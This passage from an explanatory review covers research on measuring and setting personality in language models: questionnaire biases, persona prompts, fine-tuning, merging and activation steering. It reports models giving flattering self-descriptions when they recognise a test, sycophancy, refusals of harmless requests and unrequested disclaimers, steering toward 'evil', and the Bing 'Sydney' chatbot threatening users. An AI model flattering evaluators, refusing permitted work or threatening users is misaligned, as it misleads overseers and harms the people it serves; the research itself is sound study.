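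Meyer and colleagues then added 24 scales and tasks about risk. In a choice between two lotteries, making option A the risky one instead of option B is equivalent to reversing an item. Across all 29 measures, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with how closely a model's answers agreed with one another, compared with −0.41 for people. When almost all the items pointed the same way, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which looks excellent. On balanced measures, the agreement fell to about zero, and some alphas were negative.

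This is strong evidence that a high alpha can come from something other than a trait. But the 81% to 90% figure is bias's share of the differences between models' scores, not of any one model's score. If models barely differ in their traits, even a modest bias will account for most of the differences in their scores. The bias also cancels out of the total on a questionnaire with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, and the IPIP-NEO is close to balanced.

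The bias was also smaller in better models. It averaged 0.48 on the researchers' index for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 0.23 for ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. The average person scored 0.09.

### Flattering answers

Reversed items don't detect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A respondent with this bias agrees with "I am kind" and disagrees with "I am cruel", just as a kind person would, so the bias counts as a trait in Meyer and colleagues' equations.

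In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found a way to reveal this bias. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches, gave models each batch in a new conversation, and varied the number of questions per batch. The table shows GPT-4's scores.

| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
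|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations. A change of that size would put an average person above about 88% of the population.

Salecha and colleagues think the scores shift because models recognise the test. Given five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test, its scores shifted even with a single question in the prompt, by about as much as with five questions and no announcement. A model's first few answers in a batch could also influence the rest, but that can't explain a shift when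 the prompt contains only one question.

Indiscriminate agreement might explain part of the effect, since the shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54 when the researchers reversed every item. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, so it doesn't depend on memorising the exact statements. (Many models have memorised them anyway. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers know standard inventories such as the BFI.)

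The bias was generally larger in newer and bigger models. When the number of questions rose from one to ten, Llama 2's scores moved by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. So as models improve, the habit of agreeing with everything may stop distorting test scores while this bias distorts them more.

Test designers can also try to stop respondents from choosing answers just to look good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a Big Five test with 30 pairs of statements, and the respondent has to say which statement in each pair fits better. The two statements are about different traits but sound about equally desirable, so the respondent can't decide by picking the more flattering one.

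### Wording and language

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave the 300 IPIP statements to ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 using three reasonable prompts, each devised by a different research team. One prompt listed lettered options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate", another numbered the options, and the third just asked for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). In a large majority of the comparisons, the prompts produced significantly different scores on all five traits. A question about a model's personality has no correct answer, so nobody can say which prompt gave the right scores.

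Gupta and colleagues also reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale, neither of which affects people's results, according to research they cite. ChatGPT's scores changed a great deal when 1 meant "disagree" instead of "agree". Some of this change may be due to the model misreading the scale. Rating scales usually use high numbers for agreement, and a model that assumes this when 1 means "agree" will produce reversed scores.

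*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), by contrast, reports that varying the prompt, including its language, had no obvious influence on four models' BFI scores. But the experimenters gave the models 17 to 27 statements at once, and Salecha and colleagues found that batches of that size produce a strong tendency towards flattering answers. The scores might have stayed steady because of that tendency.

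The language of the test did affect scores in a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*. According to *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, researchers in China gave the 60-item BFI-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese, and also to Le Chat in French. They repeated each test 30 times. ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 for openness in English and 4.03 in Chinese.

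If people's openness scores vary as much on this questionnaire as on the one Salecha and colleagues used, the gap of 0.71 points is about 1.3 human standard deviations. The model may have learned different norms for describing oneself from English and Chinese text, or the translated statements may be harder to agree with. Whatever the cause, ChatGPT-4o's openness score depends on the language of the questionnaire.

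The effect isn't the same for every model. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BFI*, had models label 5,000 common nouns and verbs in each language as "comedy" or "tragedy". Llama 3.1 70B consistently chose comedy for 45% of the English words and tragedy for 31%, but in Chinese it chose comedy for 28% and tragedy for 48%. GPT-4o chose comedy for 48% in both languages. (The English and Chinese lists contain different words, which may explain part of Llama's change.)

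### Why the answers fit together

These distortions don't explain why models sometimes reproduce human patterns so well. Sceptics argue that the patterns are already in the language. People who say they are the life of the party also tend to say that they talk to a lot of different people at parties, and this link is predictable from the meanings of the two statements. If questionnaire items correlate because of what they mean, a model that has learned the meanings can reproduce the correlations without having any traits.

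In August 2026 several news outlets reported that GPT-4 could predict people's answers to personality tests. The Jerusalem Post identifies the paper behind these reports as *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models*, by Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy in *iScience*. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, the researchers had GPT-4 write one questionnaire from the DSM-5, the manual psychiatrists use for diagnosis, and another from an astrology textbook. GPT-4 then estimated the average answer to each question before 600 people took the tests.

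GPT-4's estimates of the average answers correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. Its estimates of how strongly the answers to different questions would correlate with one another matched the human data at 0.74 and 0.69. GPT-4 estimated a population's responses from the text of the questions, without playing a character. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

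The answers to the astrological questions formed broader patterns that resembled established personality dimensions, rather than following the textbook's theory, which groups the signs of the zodiac by element. Everyday descriptions of character seem to contain much of this structure, even when they come from a book about star signs. Monsa suggests that models may have picked it up as a by-product of learning language.

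The semantic argument works only if "meaning" is defined broadly. In Liu and colleagues' study, language models came much closer to the human pattern than a program that only matched items by similarity of meaning. The models' training text also contains a great deal of information about how people behave. But having this information is still not the same as having a trait.

Human answers must also correlate partly because of what the questions mean, so the semantic argument alone can't show that a respondent has no traits. Criterion validity is the better test, and for a model that means checking whether its scores predict what it does outside the questionnaire.

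### A default character and a range of characters

Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models barely differed from one another, which explains why they didn't reproduce the human pattern even though models know it so well. Similarly, in a group of people who are all 170 centimetres tall, height would show no correlation with weight, even if the ruler were accurate.

The best reply to the sceptics is that the biographies Serapio-García and colleagues used supply the differences that default models lack. Meyer and colleagues' own analysis supports this reply on one point, because a habit of agreeing with everything lowers alpha on a balanced questionnaire instead of raising it. The IPIP-NEO is nearly balanced, and GPT-4o's alphas on it were at least 0.95 when it answered as different people, so agreeing with everything can't have produced them.

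Gupta and colleagues reject the method altogether. They compare it to having one person take a test repeatedly while pretending to be different people, then declaring the test reliable. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn about that person, but the method is a sensible way to find out how well an actor can play different parts.

Even as a measure of how well a model plays characters, the results depend on which characters it is given. *The Use of ChatGPT for Personality Research* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 answered as several sets of 2,000 characters, including realistic people and characters from films, the correlations between traits changed with the set. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) reports that answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't show the five-factor structure even when the models were given personas. Carpi and De Vincenzo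 (2026) argue in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* that simulated respondents must not only produce plausible scores but also vary as people do and show the same links between traits.

The two camps can therefore both be right about much of this. Meyer and colleagues say that they tested models in their default state, and their results don't contradict the finding that a model can answer consistently as a shy or sociable person. That finding also doesn't justify claiming that one company's chatbot is naturally more agreeable than another's.

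Researchers still disagree about whether the five traits stay separate when a model plays a character. Across Serapio-García and colleagues' characters, the average correlation between GPT-4o's different traits was 0.42. This is far below the 0.92 that Zierahn and colleagues found among default models, but still high by human standards. Some of the correlation may come from the biographies, since a character who struggles in one part of life may seem to struggle in others. Some may come from the same tendency towards a generally good or generally bad character. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same biographies to human actors and comparing the correlations.

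## Whether an assigned personality changes what a model does

A model can keep up a persona on a questionnaire and in status updates, yet make the same choices it would make without one. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. One team found in 2025 that an agreeable persona changed how models described themselves and very little else, but in several experiments from 2026, personas changed how models bargained, cooperated and took risks. The studies used different personas and tasks, which explains much of the disagreement.

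### Agreeable answers without agreeable behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models also did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

| Behaviour | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them |
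| Stereotyping | Match names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" |
| Honesty | Answer factual questions, state its confidence, then review the answer and state its confidence again |
| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after a user has given the opposite opinion |

In the first experiment, the models had no assigned personality. Each model completed the trait measures and tasks 27 times, with small changes to its system prompt and to the randomness of its word choice. The researchers then checked whether the models' behaviour followed their trait scores as it does in people, where, for example, more self-regulation usually means less risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

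Some of the largest models did better. The direction matched in 82% of cases for Qwen3 235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B was reliably above chance. But the test was hard to pass, because 27 runs of one model without a persona differ mostly by accident, so there was hardly any difference in personality that could affect behaviour.

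The second experiment tested imitation more directly by giving the models a persona that was either agreeable or strong in self-regulation. The researchers used three styles of prompt from earlier research and compared the results with the default. They measured the effect by how well a score predicts whether the model had the persona. A coefficient of β means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the model had the persona by $e^\beta$.

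For self-reported agreeableness β was 3.95, which multiplies the odds by about 52, but for sycophancy it was 0.03, which multiplies them by only 1.03. A reader could easily have picked out the agreeable models from their questionnaire answers, but could only have guessed from whether they gave way to the user. The self-regulation persona also raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on the card game.

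In people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team. But a persona can change a trait by far more than people ordinarily differ. If it raises agreeableness by two standard deviations, a correlation of 0.20 implies that yielding should rise by 0.4 standard deviations. For small effects, β roughly equals that rise, so a β of 0.03 is much too low.

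However, the 0.03 came from just one style of prompt. Across all three styles, β for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one result was highly significant. A β of 0.32 is not far from what the human data would predict. So the effect on behaviour was weak and depended on the wording, but it was sometimes present. The task may also be a poor test of agreeableness, since a kind person doesn't necessarily change their mind about a moral dilemma when someone disagrees.

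### Whether human questionnaires were to blame

Models may have stable dispositions that the Big Five doesn't capture. Contreras wrote a questionnaire for models that tests this. Its 300 items cover habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same qualities.

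The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings correlated at 0.51 on average with those of three language models acting as judges, so the 25 models did differ in ways that raters could detect, and the low correlation with self-reports doesn't mean the human ratings were worthless.

Because the ratings are noisy, even a perfect self-report can't correlate with them at more than $\sqrt{r_{yy}}$, where $r_{yy}$ is their reliability. For guardedness, which means caution and readiness to refuse, reliability was 0.62, so the ceiling was almost 0.8. The actual correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

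Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40 out of a possible 0.56 or so, though that figure is very uncertain with only 25 models. Even here, a model's self-rated verbosity correlated only weakly (0.12) with how many words it wrote.

The new questionnaire items described chatbots' own habits, and each model answered them consistently, but the answers still didn't predict behaviour. Unsuitable human vocabulary therefore can't be the whole reason why self-reports fail as predictors.

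Records of real work show the same gap between self-reported personality and behaviour. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 logs of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They analysed a sample of 27,803 logs from 80 models and kept only the features that recurred when the same model did different kinds of task. The models had stable habits, such as how much they planned and how energetic their language was, but these habits correlated with self-reported Big Five scores at only 0.11 on average, ignoring the sign. Extraversion and energetic language, which would be expected to go together, correlated at 0.07.

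In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as obedient and rebellious. The closed-source models' profiles most resembled helpful artificial characters from fiction, such as Data from *Star Trek*. The researchers contrast the models' claims of precision with hallucination (stating false information as fact), claims of kindness with sycophancy, and claims of obedience with failures by agents. These contrasts show that a flattering self-description can be wrong. Finding out whether the ratings contain any information would also require checking whether the models that claim the most precision hallucinate the least.

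All this evidence concerns models describing themselves without an assigned persona. A persona prompt could affect both a model's questionnaire answers and its choices, because the model processes the same prompt before producing either. This is possible even if the model's unprompted account of itself is useless.

### Personas that changed choices

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026; a different Han) found such effects in conversations between two agents. One agent's prompt listed about six adjectives for the high or low end of a single trait, and its partner had no persona. They made small talk, argued over a refund, decided which artworks to save from a museum fire, and had a conversation in which one comforted the other.

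In the refund dispute, the agent with the persona was a buyer who began by demanding a full refund. Highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of the refund by the end, while disagreeable buyers had given up less than 10% for most of the conversation. The table shows how often the two agents reached an agreement.

| Trait of the agent with the persona | Refund dispute, high and low | Museum fire, high and low |
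|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% and 0% | 90% and 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% and 0% | 50% and 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% and 20% | 80% and 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% and 0% | 90% and 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% and 10% | 90% and 30% |

Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten conversations per condition. If so, the difference between 20% and 0% is two conversations, and only the largest gaps are informative. The largest is for neuroticism in the museum task, where anxious agents agreed three times as often as calm ones. In the dispute, the anxious agents never agreed. Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret such changes as adaptation to the situation, much as people adapt, rather than inconsistency. That may be right, but without a prediction made in advance, almost any pattern would fit this interpretation.

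Another problem is that some adjectives in the prompts are close to instructions for how to negotiate. The agreeable prompt includes "cooperative", and the disagreeable one includes "argumentative" and "hostile".

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) instead used characters with short life stories, such as a trusting psychology student and a car salesman who always thinks of his own gain. Four small open models played each of the 20 characters against GPT-4.1 mini. In every round, the two players talked and then secretly chose to split or steal. If both split, each got 3 points, and if both stole, each got 1. If only one stole, that player got 5 and the other got nothing.

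Over 160 sessions of 15 rounds each, both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one player exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most. Characters the researchers classed as analytical stole from a cooperative partner most often, but there were only two, and one was a gambler who prefers a big win to a safe one. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Phi-4 and Ministral split almost every time, so their personas could have little effect, while the two Gemma models varied their play.

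Leon and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sakai and colleagues (2026), who gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Big Five personalities and had them play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with similar incentives. Agreeableness increased cooperation in all three, so the effect isn't limited to small models.

### Risk in the foraging game

The foraging game that Okada and colleagues gave to Llama 3.3 70B provides stronger evidence, because each persona was only a sentence or two about risk in general and didn't mention the game. The agent chooses a location *x* from 1 to 9 and earns *x*² points. The chance of a predator attack, which takes away 10 points, rises with *x*, and the agent has to learn the danger from experience. Predators caught the agent in 58% of the later solo rounds with the risk-seeking persona, compared with 15% with the cautious one. The risk-seeking agents still earned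 almost twice as many points.

To measure an agent's appetite for risk, the researchers fitted its choices to a formula for the value of each location:

$$Q(x) = V(x)\,(x^2)^{\theta} - \bigl(1 - V(x)\bigr)\,10^{\theta}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the agent's estimate of its chance of escaping attack, and θ is its appetite for risk. At θ = 1, the agent counts points at face value. At θ = 0, every prize counts the same, so the agent stays wherever it is safest. At θ = 1.35, the gain from the top prize of 81 points counts about 17 times as much as the loss.

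In a pilot study, Okada and colleagues compared three ways of writing the persona, each with five levels from cautious to bold and ten agents per level.

| Kind of persona | Range of average θ | Rank correlation between level and θ |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes and intentions about risk | 0.00 to 1.34 | 0.92 |
| A direct label, such as "moderately risk-tolerant" | 0.00 to 1.35 | 0.93 |
| Big Five statements | 0.07 to 0.92 | 0.88 |

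So the Big Five prompts did change decisions, and in the intended order, but they covered less than two-thirds of the range. Even the boldest Big Five persona left the agents slightly cautious. (The average for people was 0.74.)

These prompts also changed how fast agents learned from an attack and how far they applied the lesson to neighbouring locations, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to adjust only risk-taking. The other prompts may not isolate risk-taking any better. Learning rates varied even more with them, though partly because their most cautious agents never left the safest location and so revealed nothing about how they learn.

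A persona can also change behaviour a great deal without producing the behaviour it describes. The persona given to the "averse" agents tells them to seek the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses equally, which is a risk-neutral approach. It produced a θ of 0.33. With two other personas that did advise caution, every agent stayed at location 1 in every round.

### Where the findings part

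The wording of the persona explains part of the difference. "Cooperative" translates easily into making a concession, and a stated preference for bold options into choosing a location, but it is much less obvious what "agreeable" implies for a moral dilemma. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) supports this explanation in a summary of earlier research, which found that the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did. The persona effects that persisted when the story changed came from descriptions whose words matched available actions.

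Style also carries over more easily than decisions. Han, Kwon and Gratch's agreeable agents used words for positive emotion in about 10% of their text in all four settings, compared with less than 5% for disagreeable agents. The agreeable agents' success in reaching agreements varied much more between the two settings that involved a decision. In the simulated hiring negotiations of *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), assigned traits had stronger effects than anything else the researchers varied, but many of those effects were on warmth and positive sentiment. A warm tone is some evidence that the model has adopted the persona, but it doesn't show what the model will agree to.

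Personas may also affect how well models perform. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports that Big Five personas moved scores on ability tests in the direction psychologists would expect in 14 of 19 comparisons. That would be fairly unlikely by chance. However, the paper's percentages for three of the traits imply at least 23 comparisons, so the total is hard to interpret.

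Kocielnik and colleagues examined another possible cause, the conversation itself. They gave 11 models a Big Five questionnaire and questions about specific plans and attitudes, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a card game. When the questions came in the same conversation as the task, answers about plans and attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. No Big Five trait correlated with behaviour above 0.07 on any of these tasks.

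When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation fell to 0.53 for honesty and −0.07 for sycophancy. A model's stated intention to stand firm can act as an instruction to do so, but only while it remains in the conversation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a questionnaire to predict what a chatbot will do in a new conversation.

The researchers then tried to restore the link between self-reports and behavior by giving each model 30 different characters. Self-reports became steadier from one conversation to the next, but the correlation for sycophancy reached only 0.09 and that for honesty dropped to 0.38. None of the nine models without a reliable link across conversations gained one. But the researchers chose the characters for variety in background, occupation and personality, not for their attitudes to risk or disagreement, so many of the descriptions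 may have given the model no reason to change how readily it gave in. The result shows that an arbitrary character doesn't make self-reports predictive, but not what an extremely agreeable one would do.

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 short decision tasks, each kept only if people's choices correlated with the matching trait. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54 in samples of 47 or 94 people. For most of the 14 models tested, assigned personas still showed up more consistently in self-reports than in decisions. This is stronger evidence than the moral dilemmas provide, because there is direct evidence that these tasks reflect the traits in people.

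Yang and colleagues also partly closed the gap between self-report and behaviour by having each model, before choosing, state its traits, work out which of them mattered in the situation, and plan how to act consistently with them. The gap shrank in 12 of the 13 models with comparable results. Models may therefore have information about what a trait implies but not use it until something in the prompt makes it relevant. However, telling a model to be consistent also gives it a strong hint about what the experimenter wants.

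The evidence on model size conflicts. Qwen3 235B matched human patterns best in *The Personality Illusion*, but a "thinking" version of it did badly on *ActTraitBench*. Its decisions typically differed from its self-reports by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.5 for Qwen3 8B and 0.7 for people. However, *The Personality Illusion* counts how often behaviour and self-report are linked in the right direction, while *ActTraitBench* measures how far apart the scores are. A model that describes itself very favourably but makes ordinary decisions will have a large gap even if every link is in the right direction.

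### An experiment that could settle the question

Some researchers already want to rely on assigned personalities. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose studying negotiation with agents whose warmth and dominance researchers could set on a scale from 0 to 100. They argue that agents can sustain combinations that people find hard to keep up, such as being very warm and very dominant at once. Their article is a research plan and reports no experiment. They accept that a step from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as one from 70 to 80, and suggest checking the settings with questionnaires, human ratings and analysis of what the agents write. Given Contreras's results, the ratings of behaviour should count for much more than the questionnaires.

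A decisive experiment would vary the trait, the wording and the task together. Researchers could start with Serapio-García and colleagues' nine levels of each trait and write three versions of each persona. The first would use adjectives that name the behaviour, such as "cooperative". The second would show the trait only through unrelated parts of life, such as always letting friends choose the film. The third would replace the personality description with a direct instruction for the task.

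To test whether an assigned personality changes what a model does, researchers would need to run each questionnaire and each task in a separate conversation, sharing only the persona. The tasks should reflect the trait in people, and the default model's choices should fall near the middle so that a persona can shift them in either direction. Because traits predict single acts poorly even in people, the researchers would have to average over many tasks. They would also need to score the choice separately from the tone of the reply, and include both small models and the best current ones.

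The human data would predict how far the behaviour should shift. If a trait correlates with a behaviour at 0.20 in people and the persona raises the trait by three standard deviations, the behaviour should shift by about 0.6 standard deviations. If the film-night persona produced shifts of that size in refund disputes and card games, the imitation would extend to decisions the prompt never mentions. If only the personas that name the behaviour worked, a personality prompt would be little more than a vague instruction, and a developer who wanted a model to concede more would do better to ask for concessions.

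## Setting traits by training or through a model's internal activity

The influence of a persona prompt can fade as a conversation gets longer. Developers can also set a trait more directly, by training the model further on writing that displays the trait or by adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes. Neither method requires describing the trait to the model in words, so it is harder to argue that the model is just repeating its prompt. But the few direct comparisons don't show that these methods change behaviour much more than a good prompt does.

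### Training a trait into a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Big5-Chat, a collection of 100,000 dialogues, with 10,000 for each end of each trait. This produced ten models, including a very agreeable one and a very disagreeable one. The researchers then interviewed each model using questions adapted from the BFI, and a GPT model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

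| Trait | Trained to be low | Original model | Trained to be high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.06 | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02 | 3.65 | 4.89 |
| Extraversion | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Agreeableness | 1.33 | 4.24 | 4.69 |
| Neuroticism | 2.20 | 2.57 | 4.38 |

All ten scores moved in the intended direction, and the average difference between low and high was 2.8 points. Prompts that set one trait at a time moved GPT-4o's scores by 3.5 points, but on a different questionnaire. The largest change was in agreeableness, which fell from 4.24 to 1.33. Training on 10,000 rude dialogues was enough to remove the pleasant manner the original model had gained from instruction tuning, at least in an interview.

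### Adding and subtracting traits

A fine-tuned model differs from the original only in its parameters. Sun and colleagues subtracted one set of parameters from the other and called the result a personality vector. They could then add any multiple of it to the original model without further training, a technique known as model merging:

$$\phi = \theta_{\text{trait}} - \theta_{\text{original}} \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\phi$$

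Here θ stands for all of a model's parameters and φ for the personality vector. Setting α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0.5 gives a model halfway between the original and the fine-tuned one, and α = 2 moves twice as far from the original. The correlation between α and the interview score was above 0.9, and agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. When asked to describe itself, the disagreeable model at α = 1 wrote that it only cared about people who could help it. At α = 2 it called the reader a pawn and compared them to trash.

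Setting all five traits together worked less well. The models became worse at following instructions when the multiples of the five trait vectors added up to more than 2, so the researchers used at most 0.4 for each trait, less than half the strength of ordinary fine-tuning. The correlation between the intended and measured traits averaged 0.58. It rose to 0.65 when they randomly discarded half the changes in each vector and doubled the rest, which reduces clashes between vectors. Prompting the models with trait adjectives gave a higher correlation, 0.83. When a word-counting program scored the models' self-descriptions, the correlation was about 0.3 for both the prompts and the better merging method.

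One reason for the clashes is that the vectors resemble one another. Their cosine similarity was above 0.3, on a scale where vectors that point the same way score 1 and unrelated vectors of this size score close to 0. All ten models were trained on chatty, human-sounding dialogues, so each vector contains a general chatty style as well as a trait.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait, but subtracting a low-trait vector did not raise it, although they report that it did. All five trait scores instead fell below the original model's, with agreeableness dropping from 4.24 to 3.60. The altered models also began to say that an AI has no feelings, which probably earns a low rating on most traits.

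Training may not produce anything that a prompt can't. During the interview, the internal activity of a prompted model and a fine-tuned one had a similarity above 0.90 at every layer. The researchers conclude that the original model already represents the traits and that the vectors bring them out. They tested this on interviews, self-descriptions and reactions to photographs, none of which required a decision with consequences, so fine-tuned models' self-reports could differ from their behaviour as much as prompted models' do.

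### Steering a model while it writes

Activation steering leaves the parameters alone. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, its internal activity or "activations". Steering changes those numbers as the model writes:

1. Give the model text that displays a high level of the trait and text that displays a low level, and record its activity at a chosen layer.
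2. Average the activity for each set of texts.
3. Subtract the low-trait average from the high-trait average.
4. Add a multiple of the difference at the same layer each time the model produces a token.

If *h* is the activity and *v* the difference, the formula is:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}} \qquad\qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on extraverted text and (1, 2) on introverted text. The difference is (2, −1), so steering with α = 0.5 adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 0.5 from the second. Taking the difference cancels out whatever the two sets of text have in common, such as their topics. A negative α pushes the model towards introversion, and too large an α makes it write nonsense.

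Anthropic's persona vectors are the best-known example. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the process of finding these vectors, so a user only has to describe a trait. A language model then writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions likely to bring it out. The model being studied answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the vector is the difference in its average internal activity between the two sets of answers. The researchers concentrated on three traits that developers want to avoid (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) and tested two small open models.

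Adding a vector produced the trait and subtracting it suppressed the trait. The researchers could also monitor which way a model's character was drifting by measuring activity along the vector. When fine-tuning changed a model's character, even by accident, the change in behaviour correlated strongly with the shift along the vector. The researchers could also use the vectors to flag training data likely to cause such changes. Surprisingly, steering a model towards a bad trait during training helped to prevent the model from acquiring it. The steering already supplies the trait, so training changes the parameters less to produce it.

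*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes later work that extracted vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait and combined them. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same subtraction to measure a model's traits instead of asking it questions.

### Steering with a single feature

An average of a model's activity can capture more than the trait, so Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for narrower targets in a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

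For each trait, the researchers compared 500 pairs of reactions, each pair to the same situation. In one pair, someone needs reassurance after a break-up, and the speaker either comforts them warmly or sticks to practicalities. The researchers kept features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction, steered the model with each, and had a language model and psychologists judge whether the steered model's answers changed as expected. Many features didn't have the expected effect, so a feature that detects a trait doesn't necessarily control it. For example, one feature was active in 88% of the reactions at one end of conscientiousness and 10% at the other, yet steering with it barely changed what the model wrote.

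The researchers tested the final five features, one per trait, using a test based on the multiple-choice questions of Lee, Lim and colleagues. The model had to advise on a realistic situation, explain its reasoning and choose an option. The table shows how often it chose a high-trait option when the researchers pushed the trait up or down. The prompts were portraits of the kind that Jiang, Xu and colleagues developed.

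| Trait | No intervention | Prompt, up and down | Average difference, up and down | Single feature, up and down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 76% and 61% | 81% and 42% | 78% and 63% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 86% and 82% | 72% and 76% | 90% and 83% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 57% and 21% | 30% and 14% | 66% and 40% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 22% and 13% | 93% and 13% | 44% and 10% |
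| Openness | 52% | 62% and 40% | 61% and 35% | 54% and 52% |

Steering with a single feature moved every trait in the right direction, and at least 94% of the answers remained usable. But the average gap between steering a trait up and steering it down was about 17 percentage points, almost the same as with the prompts. Steering worked much better than the prompts for neuroticism and worse for extraversion, and it hardly affected openness.

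Steering with the average difference had a stronger effect but was much less reliable. It lowered extraversion even when it was meant to raise it, and the 93% for neuroticism counts only the 14% of answers that were still coherent enough to score. The comparison was somewhat unfair to this method, because the researchers tested it at only one strength and at the layer where they had found the best single feature, which may not be the best layer for an average.

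Zhang, Wang and Su then applied the five features to a test of social abilities. Agreeableness helped with managing anger but hurt some tasks that required self-assertion. Extraversion improved expressive skill but reduced attention to detail, and neuroticism improved creative skill but weakened rule-following. They note that human studies have found similar trade-offs. Psychologists have linked each trait to so many outcomes that some resemblance is easy to find, but the result is still encouraging because the prompt contained no instruction to be assertive or careless.

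### Whether some traits make a model more harmful

A chatbot can acquire bad traits that nobody chose. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a group of testers. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name, and insulted and threatened several users. In a long conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead to answers in a tone it had not intended, and temporarily limited conversations to five questions.

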